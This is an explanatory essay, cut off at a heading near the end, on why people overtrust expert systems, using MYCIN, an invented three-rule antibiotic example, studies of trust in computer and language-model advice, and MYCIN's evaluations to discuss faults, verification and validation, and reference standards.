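# Why expert systems are trusted more than they deserve, and what testing and validation can do about it

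## What is an expert system, and how can it be wrong?

An expert system is a computer program that applies stored expert knowledge, usually in the form of if-then rules, to give advice or make decisions. Researchers at Stanford University began building them in the mid-1960s, first for chemistry and then for medicine, and businesses adopted them widely in the 1980s. The name is less common now, but much of the software that warns doctors about prescriptions or applies company policies to customers still works this way.

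An expert system applies its rules the same way every time, and people who rely on it often treat its output as free of error. Whether that trust is justified depends on what faults the system can have and how many of them testing can catch.

### The parts of an expert system

The classic example is MYCIN, which a Stanford group built in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the builders' 1984 book on the project, describes a study that suggests physicians needed the advice. At a 500-bed community hospital, 340 patients were receiving antibiotics or similar drugs, and a panel of physicians and pharmacists judged 13% of the treatment decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational. Choosing a drug is difficult partly because it has to suit the patient as well as the bacterium. A drug that kills the bacterium may still be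 wrong for someone with an allergy or failing kidneys.

MYCIN has two main parts. The knowledge base stores facts and rules about infections and drugs, and the inference engine applies those rules to a particular patient to draw conclusions. The builders kept the two separate so that they could change the medical knowledge without rewriting the inference engine.

One rule that Shortliffe gives in English in *Details of the Consultation System* is roughly this: if nobody knows the organism's identity for certain, and it is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and aerobic, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. The .8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and +1 for how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. The conditions can be uncertain too. If the evidence for the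 three laboratory findings has strengths of 1.0, .8 and .6, the engine takes the weakest, .6, as the strength of the whole premise and combines it with the rule's own .8. MYCIN started with 200 rules and had almost 500 by 1978.

An engine can work through rules in two directions. Suppose the knowledge base holds "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". In forward chaining, the engine starts from the data. Given that A is true, it concludes B and then C. In backward chaining, it starts from the question, such as whether C is true. It searches for a rule that concludes C, which requires B, and then for a rule that concludes B, which requires A. If no rule can establish A, it prompts the user for the answer.

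MYCIN mostly chains backward. Its top rule applies only if the patient has an organism that requires treatment. A second rule makes that depend on whether the organism is causing significant disease. A third counts an organism as probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule can work out where the sample came from, so the program asks the physician. The direction of chaining affects which questions come up and in what order, but not whether a conclusion follows from the rules.

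Rule-based programs are now routine in clinical decision support, which is software that gives health staff alerts or advice about a particular patient. Alnattah, Jajroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making*, count them among the most mature and widely adopted uses of AI in clinical work, and note that finance, retail and manufacturing use similar rule engines. *Vaccination Schedules Recommended by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention* (2025) describes most clinical decision support in use as rule-based. It cites American data from 2015 that put the use of decision support at 68–100% in primary care practices with electronic records.

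### Three rules and a wrong answer

A very small system is enough to show the central problem. The one below is invented, and the medicine in it is crude.

- Rule 1: if the patient has a bacterial infection and no penicillin allergy, give drug A.
- Rule 2: if the patient has a bacterial infection and a penicillin allergy, give drug B.
- Rule 3, which overrides Rule 1: if the patient's kidney clearance is below 30, do not give drug A.

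Kidney clearance measures how fast the kidneys filter the blood, in millilitres per minute, and a low number means they are working poorly. Suppose drug A leaves the body through the kidneys and builds up to harmful levels when clearance is low. The expert who supplied Rule 3 meant a clearance of 60, but the number had become 30 by the time the rule reached the knowledge base.

MYCIN had the same general kinds of rules. Some listed the drugs likely to work against an organism, and others removed drugs from that list for particular patients, such as tetracycline for young children.

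Suppose a patient has a bacterial infection, no penicillin allergy and a clearance of 45. To find a drug, the engine checks the conditions of Rule 1, which can supply one. The patient has an infection and no allergy, so Rule 1 applies. Rule 2 does not apply because it requires an allergy. Rule 3 would override Rule 1 only if the clearance were below 30, so the system advises drug A.

Each of those steps is correct, but the advice is wrong. If the limit had been the number the expert had in mind, 45 would have fallen below it and Rule 3 would have ruled out drug A.

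Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Validity is a property of the steps, so a valid argument can still have a false premise. An inference engine can provide at most valid steps; the truth of the rules has to come from somewhere else. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993) make the same point about the programs themselves in *Expert system verification and validation*. An expert system is both a piece of software and a model of human knowledge, and the model may be wrong even when the software is completely verified.

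An explanation from the system would not help much here. Like MYCIN, the three-rule system could show a physician the reasoning behind its advice. It would correctly display Rule 1, the two conditions that the patient meets, and the comparison of 45 with 30, but it would not give the reason for using 30. MYCIN's tetracycline rule had the same gap. Physicians avoid tetracycline in children whose bones and teeth are still developing, but the rule contained only an age limit. An editorial note to Shortliffe's chapter points out that the rule leaves out the mechanism.

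A reader also can't always tell from general knowledge that a number is wrong. Nitrofurantoin, a real antibiotic for urinary tract infections, has a kidney limit much like the one in Rule 3. MHRA's *Nitrofurantoin now contraindicated in most patients with an estimated glomerular filtration rate* (2014), a notice from the British medicines regulator, puts the limit at 45 for most patients and allows a cautious short course for some between 30 and 44. In New Zealand the limit was 60. Medsafe's *Update on nitrofurantoin use in renal impairment* records that in September 2015 an advisory committee there saw no public health need to widen access, and Medsafe (2020) still gave 60. A patient at 50 was therefore barred from the drug in New Zealand but not in Britain. A rule with either number would look reasonable, so a hospital that copied its rules from abroad could adopt the wrong number even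 if every step of the system's inference was correct.

Still, a specialist who read Rule 3 would have a fair chance of noticing the 30, and this is the great advantage of written rules. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, another chapter of the builders' book, reports that the medical experts could examine and criticise the rules without difficulty. *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* (2025) points out that advisers built on language models, the programs behind chatbots, can take account of a patient's circumstances and hold a conversation, whereas rule-based alerts often lack specificity and arrive at a bad moment. But whatever a language model has absorbed about kidneys and drug A is spread across a vast number of numerical weights set by training on text, so a specialist has no written rule to read and correct. The model will write out a rule on request,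 but nothing guarantees that its next piece of advice will follow that rule.

### Where errors enter

The wrong number in Rule 3 is one of several kinds of mistake. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2017) collects 68 real cases from 14 American health care sites and sorts them by cause. Most came from interviews and voluntary reports, so the counts are a poor guide to how common each cause is in general, but the cases do show that these causes occur in practice.

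Sometimes the knowledge is wrong or incomplete before anyone writes it down. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* distinguishes algorithms, which are guaranteed to find the answer if there is one, from heuristics, which are faster and usually work. To open a safe, for example, you could use an algorithm and try every combination, or use a heuristic and listen for the tumblers to drop. Most medical knowledge is heuristic, so even a well-made rule will fail some patients. Experts also forget things. In one case that Wright and colleagues describe, an alert should have covered patients on any form of heparin, a blood thinner, but the expert specified only one form, so patients on the other got no alert. The team attributed 11 of the 68 malfunctions to faulty conception of this kind.

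In 14 other cases, the largest group, the design was sound but someone built it incorrectly. One medical centre wanted an alert for women in a set age range, for example 16 to 25, who had not had a recent chlamydia test. The expert designed the rule correctly, but an analyst entered the wrong lower age, such as 10 instead of 16. This is almost exactly the error in Rule 3. There are many chances to make this error, because the person who knows the medicine is usually not the person who builds the rule. *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* (2026) describes clinicians and developers passing rule sets back and forth through repeated rounds of extraction, evaluation and validation, though the clinicians have little time for it.

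Rules that are each correct can also produce a wrong result together. For a patient with an infection, no allergy and a clearance of 20, Rule 3 correctly rules out drug A, but Rule 2 offers drug B only to patients with an allergy, so the system recommends nothing. Correcting Rule 3's threshold to 60 would expose the same gap for the patient with a clearance of 45. Certainty factors add a subtler problem. Tsai, Vishnuvajjala and Zhang (1997), in *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, warn that if the same piece of knowledge appears twice in the knowledge base, the engine may count it twice and end up with more confidence than the evidence supports. Such suspicious patterns among rules are called anomalies, and software can search for many of them.

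The inference engine is a program and can have bugs. If it ignored the instruction that Rule 3 overrides Rule 1, a patient with a clearance of 20 would get drug A even though all three rules were written as intended. Many developers never examine the engine, because they buy a shell, a ready-made engine with an empty knowledge base. O'Keefe and O'Leary observe that developers then assume the shell's maker has verified the engine, although specifications of what an engine does are rare. An engine can also contain medical judgement. In early MYCIN, ordinary program code outside the rules picked the first-choice drug, and Shortliffe concedes that the procedure was "somewhat arbitrary".

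An expert system can also be wrong because of the data about the patient. Even with the correct limit, Rule 3 fails if it uses last month's clearance of 75 for someone whose clearance has since fallen to 45. Wright and colleagues found rules that needed a number for a potassium test and malfunctioned when the laboratory returned the words "specimen hemolyzed" (the blood cells had burst). Other rules malfunctioned when a record system began storing weights in kilograms instead of pounds.

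Finally, a rule can be true when its author writes it and become false later. One centre had an alert that reminded physicians to check blood levels of carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug. When a new brand came onto the market, staff added it to the hospital's drug list but not to the rule, so the reminders stopped without warning for patients on that brand. MYCIN faced the same risk. Its figures for which drugs would work against which bacteria came from Stanford's microbiology laboratory, so they were reliable only for that hospital, and only while resistance there stayed the same.

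### Fault, failure, verification and validation

Engineers call the 30 in Rule 3 a fault, meaning a defect in the system. They call the advice to give drug A to the patient with a clearance of 45 a failure, meaning a wrong output that the fault produces in a particular case. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls a fault dormant while it is not causing trouble.

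The fault in Rule 3 causes a failure only when the patient has a bacterial infection, no penicillin allergy, and a clearance of at least 30 but below 60. The system correctly gives drug A to a patient with a clearance of 90 and correctly withholds it from a patient at 20. A patient with the allergy gets drug B whatever the clearance. A clinic full of young people with healthy kidneys could use the system for years without a failure, while a clinic for the elderly might have one every day. The fault is the same in both clinics, which is why Tsai and colleagues caution against reading many failures as a sign of many faults.

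("Error" is a less settled word. Tsai and colleagues, following the standard terminology of the engineering body IEEE, use it for the human mistake that puts a fault into the system. Avizienis and colleagues use it for the incorrect internal state that comes between a fault and a failure.)

Verification and validation are the two broad ways of checking for these errors. Verification checks that the system has the formal properties and behaviour its specification requires. Validation checks that it gives acceptable answers for the real task and the people who use it. O'Keefe and O'Leary repeat the well-known slogans that verification means "building the system right" and validation means "building the right system".

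Which of them would catch the 30 depends on where the mistake was made. If the written specification gives 60 and a programmer typed 30, comparing the rule with the specification exposes the fault. If the specification itself gives 30, the system matches it and passes, and only a check against something outside the documents, such as a kidney specialist's judgement or what happens to patients, will reveal the problem. Avizienis and colleagues allow for both kinds of failure, those where a system departs from its specification and those where the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The IEEE glossary that Tsai and colleagues quote handles the second kind less well, because it defines validation as checking against "specified requirements", and those requirements could also contain the 30.

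Expert systems often have no specification. Tsai and colleagues report survey results in which 52% of systems had no documented requirements and 43% used a prototype, an early version of the program, as the requirements. They write that such systems can only be checked by validating them against experts or users.

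## Do people believe that expert systems make no mistakes, and why?

When a system has no written specification, its users may be the only people in a position to notice its mistakes, and they are unlikely to look for mistakes if they think it can't make any. Researchers have seldom asked users directly whether an expert system can be wrong. Most of the evidence comes indirectly from experiments on how people rate a computer's advice and whether they follow it when it is wrong.

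### The same advice under two labels

In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) kept the advice fixed and changed only its supposed author. Their 84 subjects considered expert systems more objective and more rational than human advisers. Since the arguments were the same, this difference presumably came from beliefs about computers that the subjects already held.

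Subjects also thought a problem was easier when the experimenters attributed the advice to an expert system and displayed it as if-then rules. Someone who thinks a problem is easy has less reason to check the answer.

Still, people can call an adviser objective without believing it is infallible. *Credibility and Computing Technology* (Tseng and Fogg, 1999), a review of research on when people believe computers, divides credibility into trustworthiness, which includes being unbiased, and expertise, which means knowledge and competence. Objectivity falls under trustworthiness. The three-rule system with the wrong kidney limit is about as objective as an adviser can be, because it gives any two patients with the same readings the same advice, but that advice can be wrong for both.

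In Dijkstra (1999), *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, 36 subjects agreed with the expert system's incorrect advice every time, and 35 disagreed at least once. Those who always agreed experienced less mental effort, scored lower on recall questions and found the cases easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had just trusted the system.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the subjects' own behavior determined which group they were in. Low effort may have led to agreement, or people who found the wrong advice convincing may have seen no reason to work harder. The poor recall does count against the idea that they checked the advice carefully and were persuaded. The even split may also overstate the subjects' vigilance, because the 35 include anyone who objected once and accepted everything else.

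Even professionals can trust expert systems too much in their own field. In *True and False Dependence on Technology*, Will (1991) gave novices and experienced engineers a faulty expert system for interpreting oil well tests. Both groups expressed confidence in its wrong answers.

The task may be part of the reason. To interpret a well test, an engineer chooses a mathematical model of the well. AIAI's *SPIRIT*, which describes another expert system for the same job, explains that the data come from several professions and are quite uncertain, and that different models sometimes produce the same response. A wrong model can therefore fit the measurements about as well as the right one, so an expert who looks for a contradiction may not find one.

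### Evidence that people trust computers less

Tseng and Fogg, however, were surprised to find no solid experimental evidence that people consider computers more credible than humans. In studies that compared the two directly, people rated computers no higher than human experts, and sometimes lower. Earlier writers cited by Tseng and Fogg had said that people see computers as "magical", "faultless" and possessed of "superior wisdom".

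*People's Perception of Human and Computer Advice* (Waern and Ramberg, 1996) is among the studies that found lower ratings for the computer. Tseng and Fogg also cite it as finding that people who don't know a subject are more inclined to believe a computer about it. This suggests that trust in a computer depends on the person and the subject, and that the lower ratings don't reflect a general distrust of computers.

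Medicine is one area where people have preferred human advice to a computer's. In *Do patients trust computers?*, Promberger and Baron (2006) asked subjects to imagine that they were patients deciding whether to have an operation, and found them more likely to follow a physician's recommendation than a computer program's. People have also relied on friends over automated recommendations for books, films and jokes, according to the review of earlier work in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019).

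In Logg and colleagues' own experiments, people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In one, participants estimated a person's weight, saw a second estimate and could then revise their own. They moved 45% of the way towards the second estimate if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from a person, although the advice was the same. People who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than the others did, and were less accurate as a result.

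Anyone who believed that the algorithm was never wrong should have moved all the way to its estimate. On average, these participants moved only 45% of the way. They preferred the algorithm's advice to another person's, but still gave more weight to their own first guess.

The best-known contrary evidence concerns how people react after a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people choose between forecasts from a statistical model and forecasts from a human. People who had watched the model perform, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. Process Online's *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor* describes an experiment by Prahl and Van Swol in which participants had help from either a computer system or a person experienced in running operating rooms. The advice was bad only once,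 on the seventh of 14 trials. Participants then quickly abandoned the computer, but they were much more forgiving of the human.

Before the mistake, participants had not trusted the computer more than the human, as they presumably would have if they had thought it infallible. Their reaction therefore doesn't prove that they had expected the computer to be perfect and felt let down. People also don't always react so strongly. Tseng and Fogg mention a study of a car navigation system in which drivers did not dismiss the system even at error rates as high as 30%.

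People lose trust in a computer over a mistake only if they recognise it as one. This largely reconciles the two bodies of evidence. If Drug A harms the patient whose clearance is 45, the harm may appear weeks after the consultation. The physician may then attribute it to the illness and see no sign that the system has ever been wrong.

### Trust without feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the role of feedback using language models in place of expert systems. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with a model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions, depending on the group. On the fifth, they instructed it to argue against the participant's original answer.

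In one experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95% of those whose adviser had always been right accepted its answer, compared with 61% of those whose adviser had been wrong all four times. In a second experiment, participants never learned the correct answers, and they accepted the fifth answer about equally often whether the adviser had been right (90%) or wrong (89%) all four times.

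The participants had been very unsure about these questions, so they were easy to sway. In a third experiment, the last question was the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of participants gave in if the adviser had always been right before, and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

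Participants trusted the adviser highly from the first question, and their trust fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. The researchers had expected them to start out wary and to trust the adviser once it had proved itself. In a fourth experiment, some participants talked with a language model and others with another participant who had the same job of persuading them. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, 83% accepted the model's answer and 50% accepted the human's.

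That last comparison is weaker evidence about people's beliefs about machines than it seems. The human advisers were ordinary participants with no special knowledge of the questions. The model's messages were also about four times as long as theirs, so it may have persuaded people by arguing more. The researchers never told participants whether their adviser was a person or a model, although 94% of those who talked with the model guessed correctly. The experiments on feedback are stronger evidence because they kept the adviser the same and varied only what participants knew about its mistakes.

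### Where the trust comes from

Psychologists and engineers have proposed several causes, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The simplest reason people trust expert systems too much is the word "expert". Tseng and Fogg describe an experiment in which people found a technology more credible when it was labeled "specialist" than "generalist", even though only the label differed. A title is reasonable evidence of competence if someone independent awards it after a test, as a medical board does, but an expert system gets its title from the people who build it. They call it "expert" because its rules came from an expert, which doesn't show how well the program performs.

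Formal rules add an appearance of precision. "Clearance below 30" looks as rigorous as "clearance below 60". Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, pointed out that the rules in systems like MYCIN state knowledge explicitly but often don't specify its limits. A specialist explaining Rule 3 in person might add that the number is a rough guide, or that it doesn't hold for someone on dialysis. The rule can't include such remarks unless somebody turns them into further conditions. A written rule helps a specialist who reads it critically, but it can also reassure people who only glance at it.

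It isn't clear whether users would be more careful if they understood the system better. Tseng and Fogg found mixed results. In one study, people who knew more about how a computer system worked found it less credible, but other studies found the opposite.

Expert systems' consistency can also make people trust them too much. If a doctor gives different answers about the same patient on Monday and Tuesday, at least one is wrong, so people sensibly treat inconsistency as a warning sign. They can then easily mistake consistency for knowledge, even though a rule engine gives the same answer on both days whether its rules are right or wrong.

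There is little direct evidence that people mistake consistency for accuracy. The closest is a survey of 1,503 Americans in May 2025 by Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Respondents read short explanations of generative AI, which produces text and images, and highlighted the words they liked or disliked. They were cool towards passages about AI getting things wrong, and particularly unfavourable towards one about inconsistent results. People therefore seem to care a great deal about consistency, though this doesn't show that they mistake it for accuracy.

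Dijkstra's own explanation was the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a psychological theory of persuasion. As Commerford and Holman (2022) explain in *Evidence specificity and auditors' heuristic responses to human and non-human specialists*, people examine the arguments in a message when they put a lot of effort into evaluating it, and fall back on simple rules of thumb when they put in little. For the user of an expert system, an obvious rule is that experts are usually right.

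Such a rule of thumb can be sensible. Nobody can rework every answer, and if you did, there would be little point in having the adviser. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the participants who scored highest on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thinking were the best at resisting persuasion, which fits the theory. A result from the third experiment fits less well. A single line telling participants which answer was correct persuaded 17% of those who saw only that line, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. If people had merely been deferring to a computer, the bare answer should have worked about as well. Many of those who had a conversation must have been listening to the arguments, which were false, or at least have been impressed by the number of them.

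Past success is a better reason for trust than any of these. In the fourth experiment, participants with feedback accepted the language model's final answer 90% of the time if it had been right on all four earlier questions, and 55% if it had been right on two. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, so a good record made much less difference. Trusting an adviser more after it has been right is rational if the earlier cases resemble the next one. The clinic with young, healthy patients would have good reason to be pleased with the three-rule system, but those patients don't test Rule 3's limit. The staff may have stopped checking the system's advice long before an elderly patient with poor kidneys comes in. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said that they had checked the results at first but did so less as they came to trust them.

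Finally, sellers have little reason to point out a product's weaknesses. Tseng and Fogg note that companies marketed computerised weather prediction, car diagnosis and even dating as more reliable than the human alternative. A buyer who sees only successful demonstrations can't know which cases the seller left out.

Many chatbots now carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Kelley and colleagues found that people welcomed reminders to check the results but disliked being reminded that AI makes errors. The researchers advise developers to avoid vague, repeated warnings. Three of the five authors work at Google, which sells such products and would prefer not to talk about errors, so the advice is convenient for the company. It is still defensible, because "double-check this" at least gives the user something to do.

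### Does anyone think the advice is error-free?

When researchers ask people directly, few say that AI is always right. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 2% said that generative AI never makes mistakes, 18% said that it rarely does, and 70% said that it does at least sometimes. Only 11% found its results very trustworthy.

People who use chatbots often report seeing errors. In the survey behind *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% had come across inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, though about a third of those said it happened rarely. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes.

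People are similarly lukewarm about health advice from AI. Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,111 American adults in October 2025 for *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* Among people who got health information from doctors and other providers, 65% called it extremely or very accurate. Most of those who got it from chatbots chose "somewhat accurate". In an earlier Annenberg Public Policy Center poll, 63% found AI-generated answers to health questions reliable despite the disclaimers, according to Digital Watch's *Online health search grows, but scepticism about AI stays high*. That figure combines "somewhat" and "very" reliable, so the two surveys may not conflict.

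These surveys are all about generative AI, which has a public reputation for making things up. A program that checks prescriptions against a list of rules has no such reputation, and a nurse who distrusts chatbots may never have wondered whether the prescription checker could be wrong. The share of users who think a rule-based system never errs could well be higher than 2%, but the older experiments don't show that it is close to a majority. Dijkstra's subjects said expert systems were more objective than people, and Will's engineers said they were confident in particular answers, though neither statement implies that the system can't make a mistake.

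People often act as if expert systems were error-free, even when they are aware that the systems can be wrong. In Dijkstra's 1999 study, about half the subjects never disagreed with wrong advice. Jones and colleagues told their participants at the outset that the adviser might not always be correct and asked them to think critically. Participants without feedback still followed an adviser that had been wrong on all of the first four questions as often as one that had been right on all four. Afterwards, they showed some awareness of the difference. On a seven-point scale for how often the adviser said something wrong, they gave the first adviser 4.0 and the second 3.0.

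Checking habits show the same gap between a general belief and a particular decision. Of the 890 people who gave Kelley and colleagues a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes and 24% said they rarely or never did. These are self-reports, and people probably overstate how often they check. About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. That would catch an absurd answer, but a recommendation of drug A for a patient with a clearance of 45 doesn't look absurd.

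Believing that a tool makes mistakes is consistent with accepting all its answers. Suppose you think that one answer in 20 is wrong but can't tell which. You could reject all 20, redo them yourself, or accept them all, including the mistake. If you would have got three wrong on your own, accepting them all is the most accurate option and the least work. If the tool is really wrong five times in 20, accepting them all is a bad choice, but without feedback you would have no way of finding out.

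## How often are expert systems wrong, and who decides what is right?

Counting a tool's mistakes requires a set of answers to compare its output with, which researchers call a reference standard. Such answers are easy to produce for a program that adds up invoices, but hard for one that chooses antibiotics before the laboratory has identified the bacterium. Competent doctors may disagree about the best choice, and the patient's recovery or death may not show whether the choice was right. MYCIN's builders worked on this problem through most of the 1970s. They evaluated the program three times and learned at least as much about how to evaluate it as about MYCIN itself.

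### MYCIN's three evaluations

By 1973 MYCIN's builders had run about a hundred cases of bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood) through the system and revised the rules whenever they found a problem. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of their 1984 book, reports that members of the team were increasingly impressed with MYCIN's advice. They also knew that outsiders would not accept anecdotes, so Shortliffe designed a formal test.

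Five infectious disease specialists at Stanford reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 cases. Each ran the first case himself and read printouts of the other 14. They approved of just under 75% of the advice. This disappointed the builders, who wanted a majority of experts to approve in at least 90% of cases before anyone used MYCIN on patients. But nobody had measured how often experts would approve of another expert's advice, so the builders couldn't tell whether 75% was poor. The specialists complained that they couldn't get a feel for a patient from a printout, and they may have judged the advice more strictly because they knew it came from a program.

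The second study fixed some of these problems. Ten evaluators, half of them from outside Stanford, were paid a small fee to work from copies of 15 patients' charts, though some took more than a year to return the forms. The builders had improved the rules considerably since the first study, yet approval was again about 75%. The evaluators still knew they were judging a computer, and one objected that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". The builders began to wonder whether 75% was close to the highest approval rate anyone could get from a panel of experts.

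In the third study, they hid the source of the advice. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) published it as *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, and the builders' book contains an edited version, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the lining of the brain. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a more junior specialist, a resident and a medical student each prescribed a treatment for every case from a written summary. The treatment the patient had actually received counted as the tenth prescription.

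Eight meningitis experts from other institutions then read each summary, chose their own treatment, and rated the ten prescriptions. The prescriptions came in random order and a standard format, and the experts didn't know that one prescriber was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the expert thought it equivalent to his own choice or a reasonable alternative. With eight experts and ten cases, each prescriber received 80 ratings.

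| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings | Cases (of 10) that a majority accepted | Cases (of 10) where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialists, average of five | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Junior specialist | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
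| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases are too few to rank close competitors. The result still supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the specialists.

Nothing suggests that MYCIN was much better in the third study than in the earlier ones. According to the builders' chapter, a majority of experts approved in 75% of cases in the earlier studies, and the matching figure in the third is 70%. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the third study covered a different disease and used deliberately hard cases. The change was that the builders now had human scores to compare with MYCIN's, and those were lower than anyone had assumed. The builders' chapter still overstates them, giving the faculty's ratings as 70–80% at best when the highest in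 the published table is 62.5%.

### How far the experts agreed with one another

MYCIN's scores measured its agreement with evaluators who sometimes disagreed with each other about the right treatment. In one of the three cases in which it failed to win a majority, the patient had meningococcal meningitis and MYCIN prescribed penicillin. Four evaluators had also chosen penicillin. The other four had chosen penicillin with a second drug, chloramphenicol, and they marked MYCIN's treatment unacceptable.

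In 1979 Reed Letsinger, then a graduate student in the group, went back over all 800 ratings to see how common this was. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports what he found.

He first looked for ratings that contradicted each other. In 15 instances, an evaluator rejected a treatment identical to the one he had just recommended. In another 22, an evaluator gave different ratings to identical treatments for the same patient. Together these were 37 of the 800, or 4.6%. The likely cause was the form, which showed doses as well as drugs. The evaluators were supposed to ignore the doses when judging the choice of drug, but some apparently didn't.

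Next he counted how many of the eight evaluators accepted each of the 100 prescriptions. He called a prescription generally acceptable if six or more accepted it, and generally unacceptable if two or fewer did. Fifty-three prescriptions fell in between, with no two-thirds majority either way, so the panel had no clear answer to mark anyone against for more than half of the prescriptions.

Finally, he paired the evaluators in every possible way. On average, two evaluators gave the same verdict on a prescription 59.1% of the time, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. The evaluators accepted 428 of the 800 prescriptions they rated, or 53.5%. Two people who each accepted 53.5% at random, without reading the cases, would agree about half the time (0.535² + 0.465² ≈ 0.50). The experts' knowledge of meningitis raised their agreement only about nine percentage points above that.

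Letsinger looked for a cause of the disagreement that he could correct for. The disagreement was spread fairly evenly over cases and prescribers, so a few confusing cases or odd prescribers had not produced most of it. Pairs of evaluators with similar strictness agreed no more than other pairs, so differences in strictness did not explain it either. He found slight signs of rival schools of thought, but they were too weak to explain much.

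Such disagreement can hide differences in skill. If evaluators agree no more than they disagree, every prescriber gets about four votes out of eight, and the best doctor looks much like the worst. A tie between a program and a panel of specialists may then mean that they are equally good, or that the test couldn't have detected a difference. The disagreement in the MYCIN study wasn't that severe, since the student came clearly last.

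Letsinger also scored the evaluators themselves. When an evaluator's own treatment matched one of the ten prescriptions, the other seven evaluators had in effect rated it. On this measure the national experts averaged 69.9%. They may have had an advantage, because they could look at the ten prescriptions before writing down their own choice. Even so, the experts who set the standard scored well below the 90% that MYCIN's builders had once demanded of it.

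### Agreeing with experts and being right

MYCIN's builders knew that experts' approval did not make an answer correct. Their chapter describes two reference standards: what eventually turns out to be correct, and what a human expert recommends when given the same information as the program. They chose the second, and accepted that MYCIN would get credit for any answer it shared with the experts, even a mistaken one.

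There are good reasons not to judge an expert system's advice by how the case turns out. Suppose MYCIN recommends drugs against the four most likely bacteria, and the laboratory later finds a rare fifth that no expert had expected. It seems unfair to call the advice a mistake. Whether the patient survives doesn't settle the question either, because some patients die on the best available treatment and others recover on a bad one.

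The last column of the table is closer to the first standard because it compares each treatment with the organism that the laboratory eventually identified. The ranking is different here, as the lowest-rated faculty specialist never missed a treatable organism and the highest-rated one missed one. But a doctor can do well on this measure by prescribing more drugs than the patient needs. The physicians who treated the patients never missed an organism either, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. Yu and colleagues point out that one drug or none would have been enough in six of those eight. Extra drugs can have toxic effects and encourage further infections.

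Two equally accurate programs can differ widely in how often they agree with a specialist. Suppose each case has two possible answers, and the specialist is right about 80 patients in 100. A program that copies all her answers agrees with her 100% of the time and is right 80% of the time. A second program is also right 80% of the time, but its mistakes are independent of hers. She and this program are both right about 64 patients and both wrong about 4, so they agree on only 68. Judged by agreement, the second program looks far worse than the first, but it is more useful to her because its disagreements point to patients who need a second look.

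The main danger in marking an expert system against experts is that they may share its mistakes, since its rules came from experts. If everyone on the panel had learned the wrong kidney limit of 30, they would mark the three-rule system's wrong answer for a patient with a clearance of 45 as correct.

When an expert system and a human disagree, the system is sometimes right. In *Performing and Managing Expert System Validation*, O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993) mention a personnel selection system that one of them helped to develop. In several test cases where the system differed from the earlier human decision, the human had missed or misread something. Under the usual rule that the expert is always correct, those cases would have counted as the system's errors.

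A system that is as good as an expert can still make many mistakes, because the expert's own error rate may be high in hard cases. MYCIN had the best score of the ten prescribers, yet evaluators rejected its advice 35% of the time. Not all of those rejections were errors by MYCIN. In some cases the evaluator may have been wrong, or experts may have disagreed about what the patient should get.

Judging a system by its percentage of correct answers instead of by expert opinion doesn't solve the problem either. O'Keefe and O'Leary call claims such as "90% correct" meaningless, because the figure depends on the cases. If 4% of firms go bankrupt in a year, a program that always predicts "no bankruptcy" is 96% correct but never identifies a firm that will fail. Outcomes can also depend on the experts' own decisions. If a bank withdraws its money from a company because its expert predicts that the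 company will do badly, the withdrawal may cause the company to fail and make the expert seem right.

### A test with known answers

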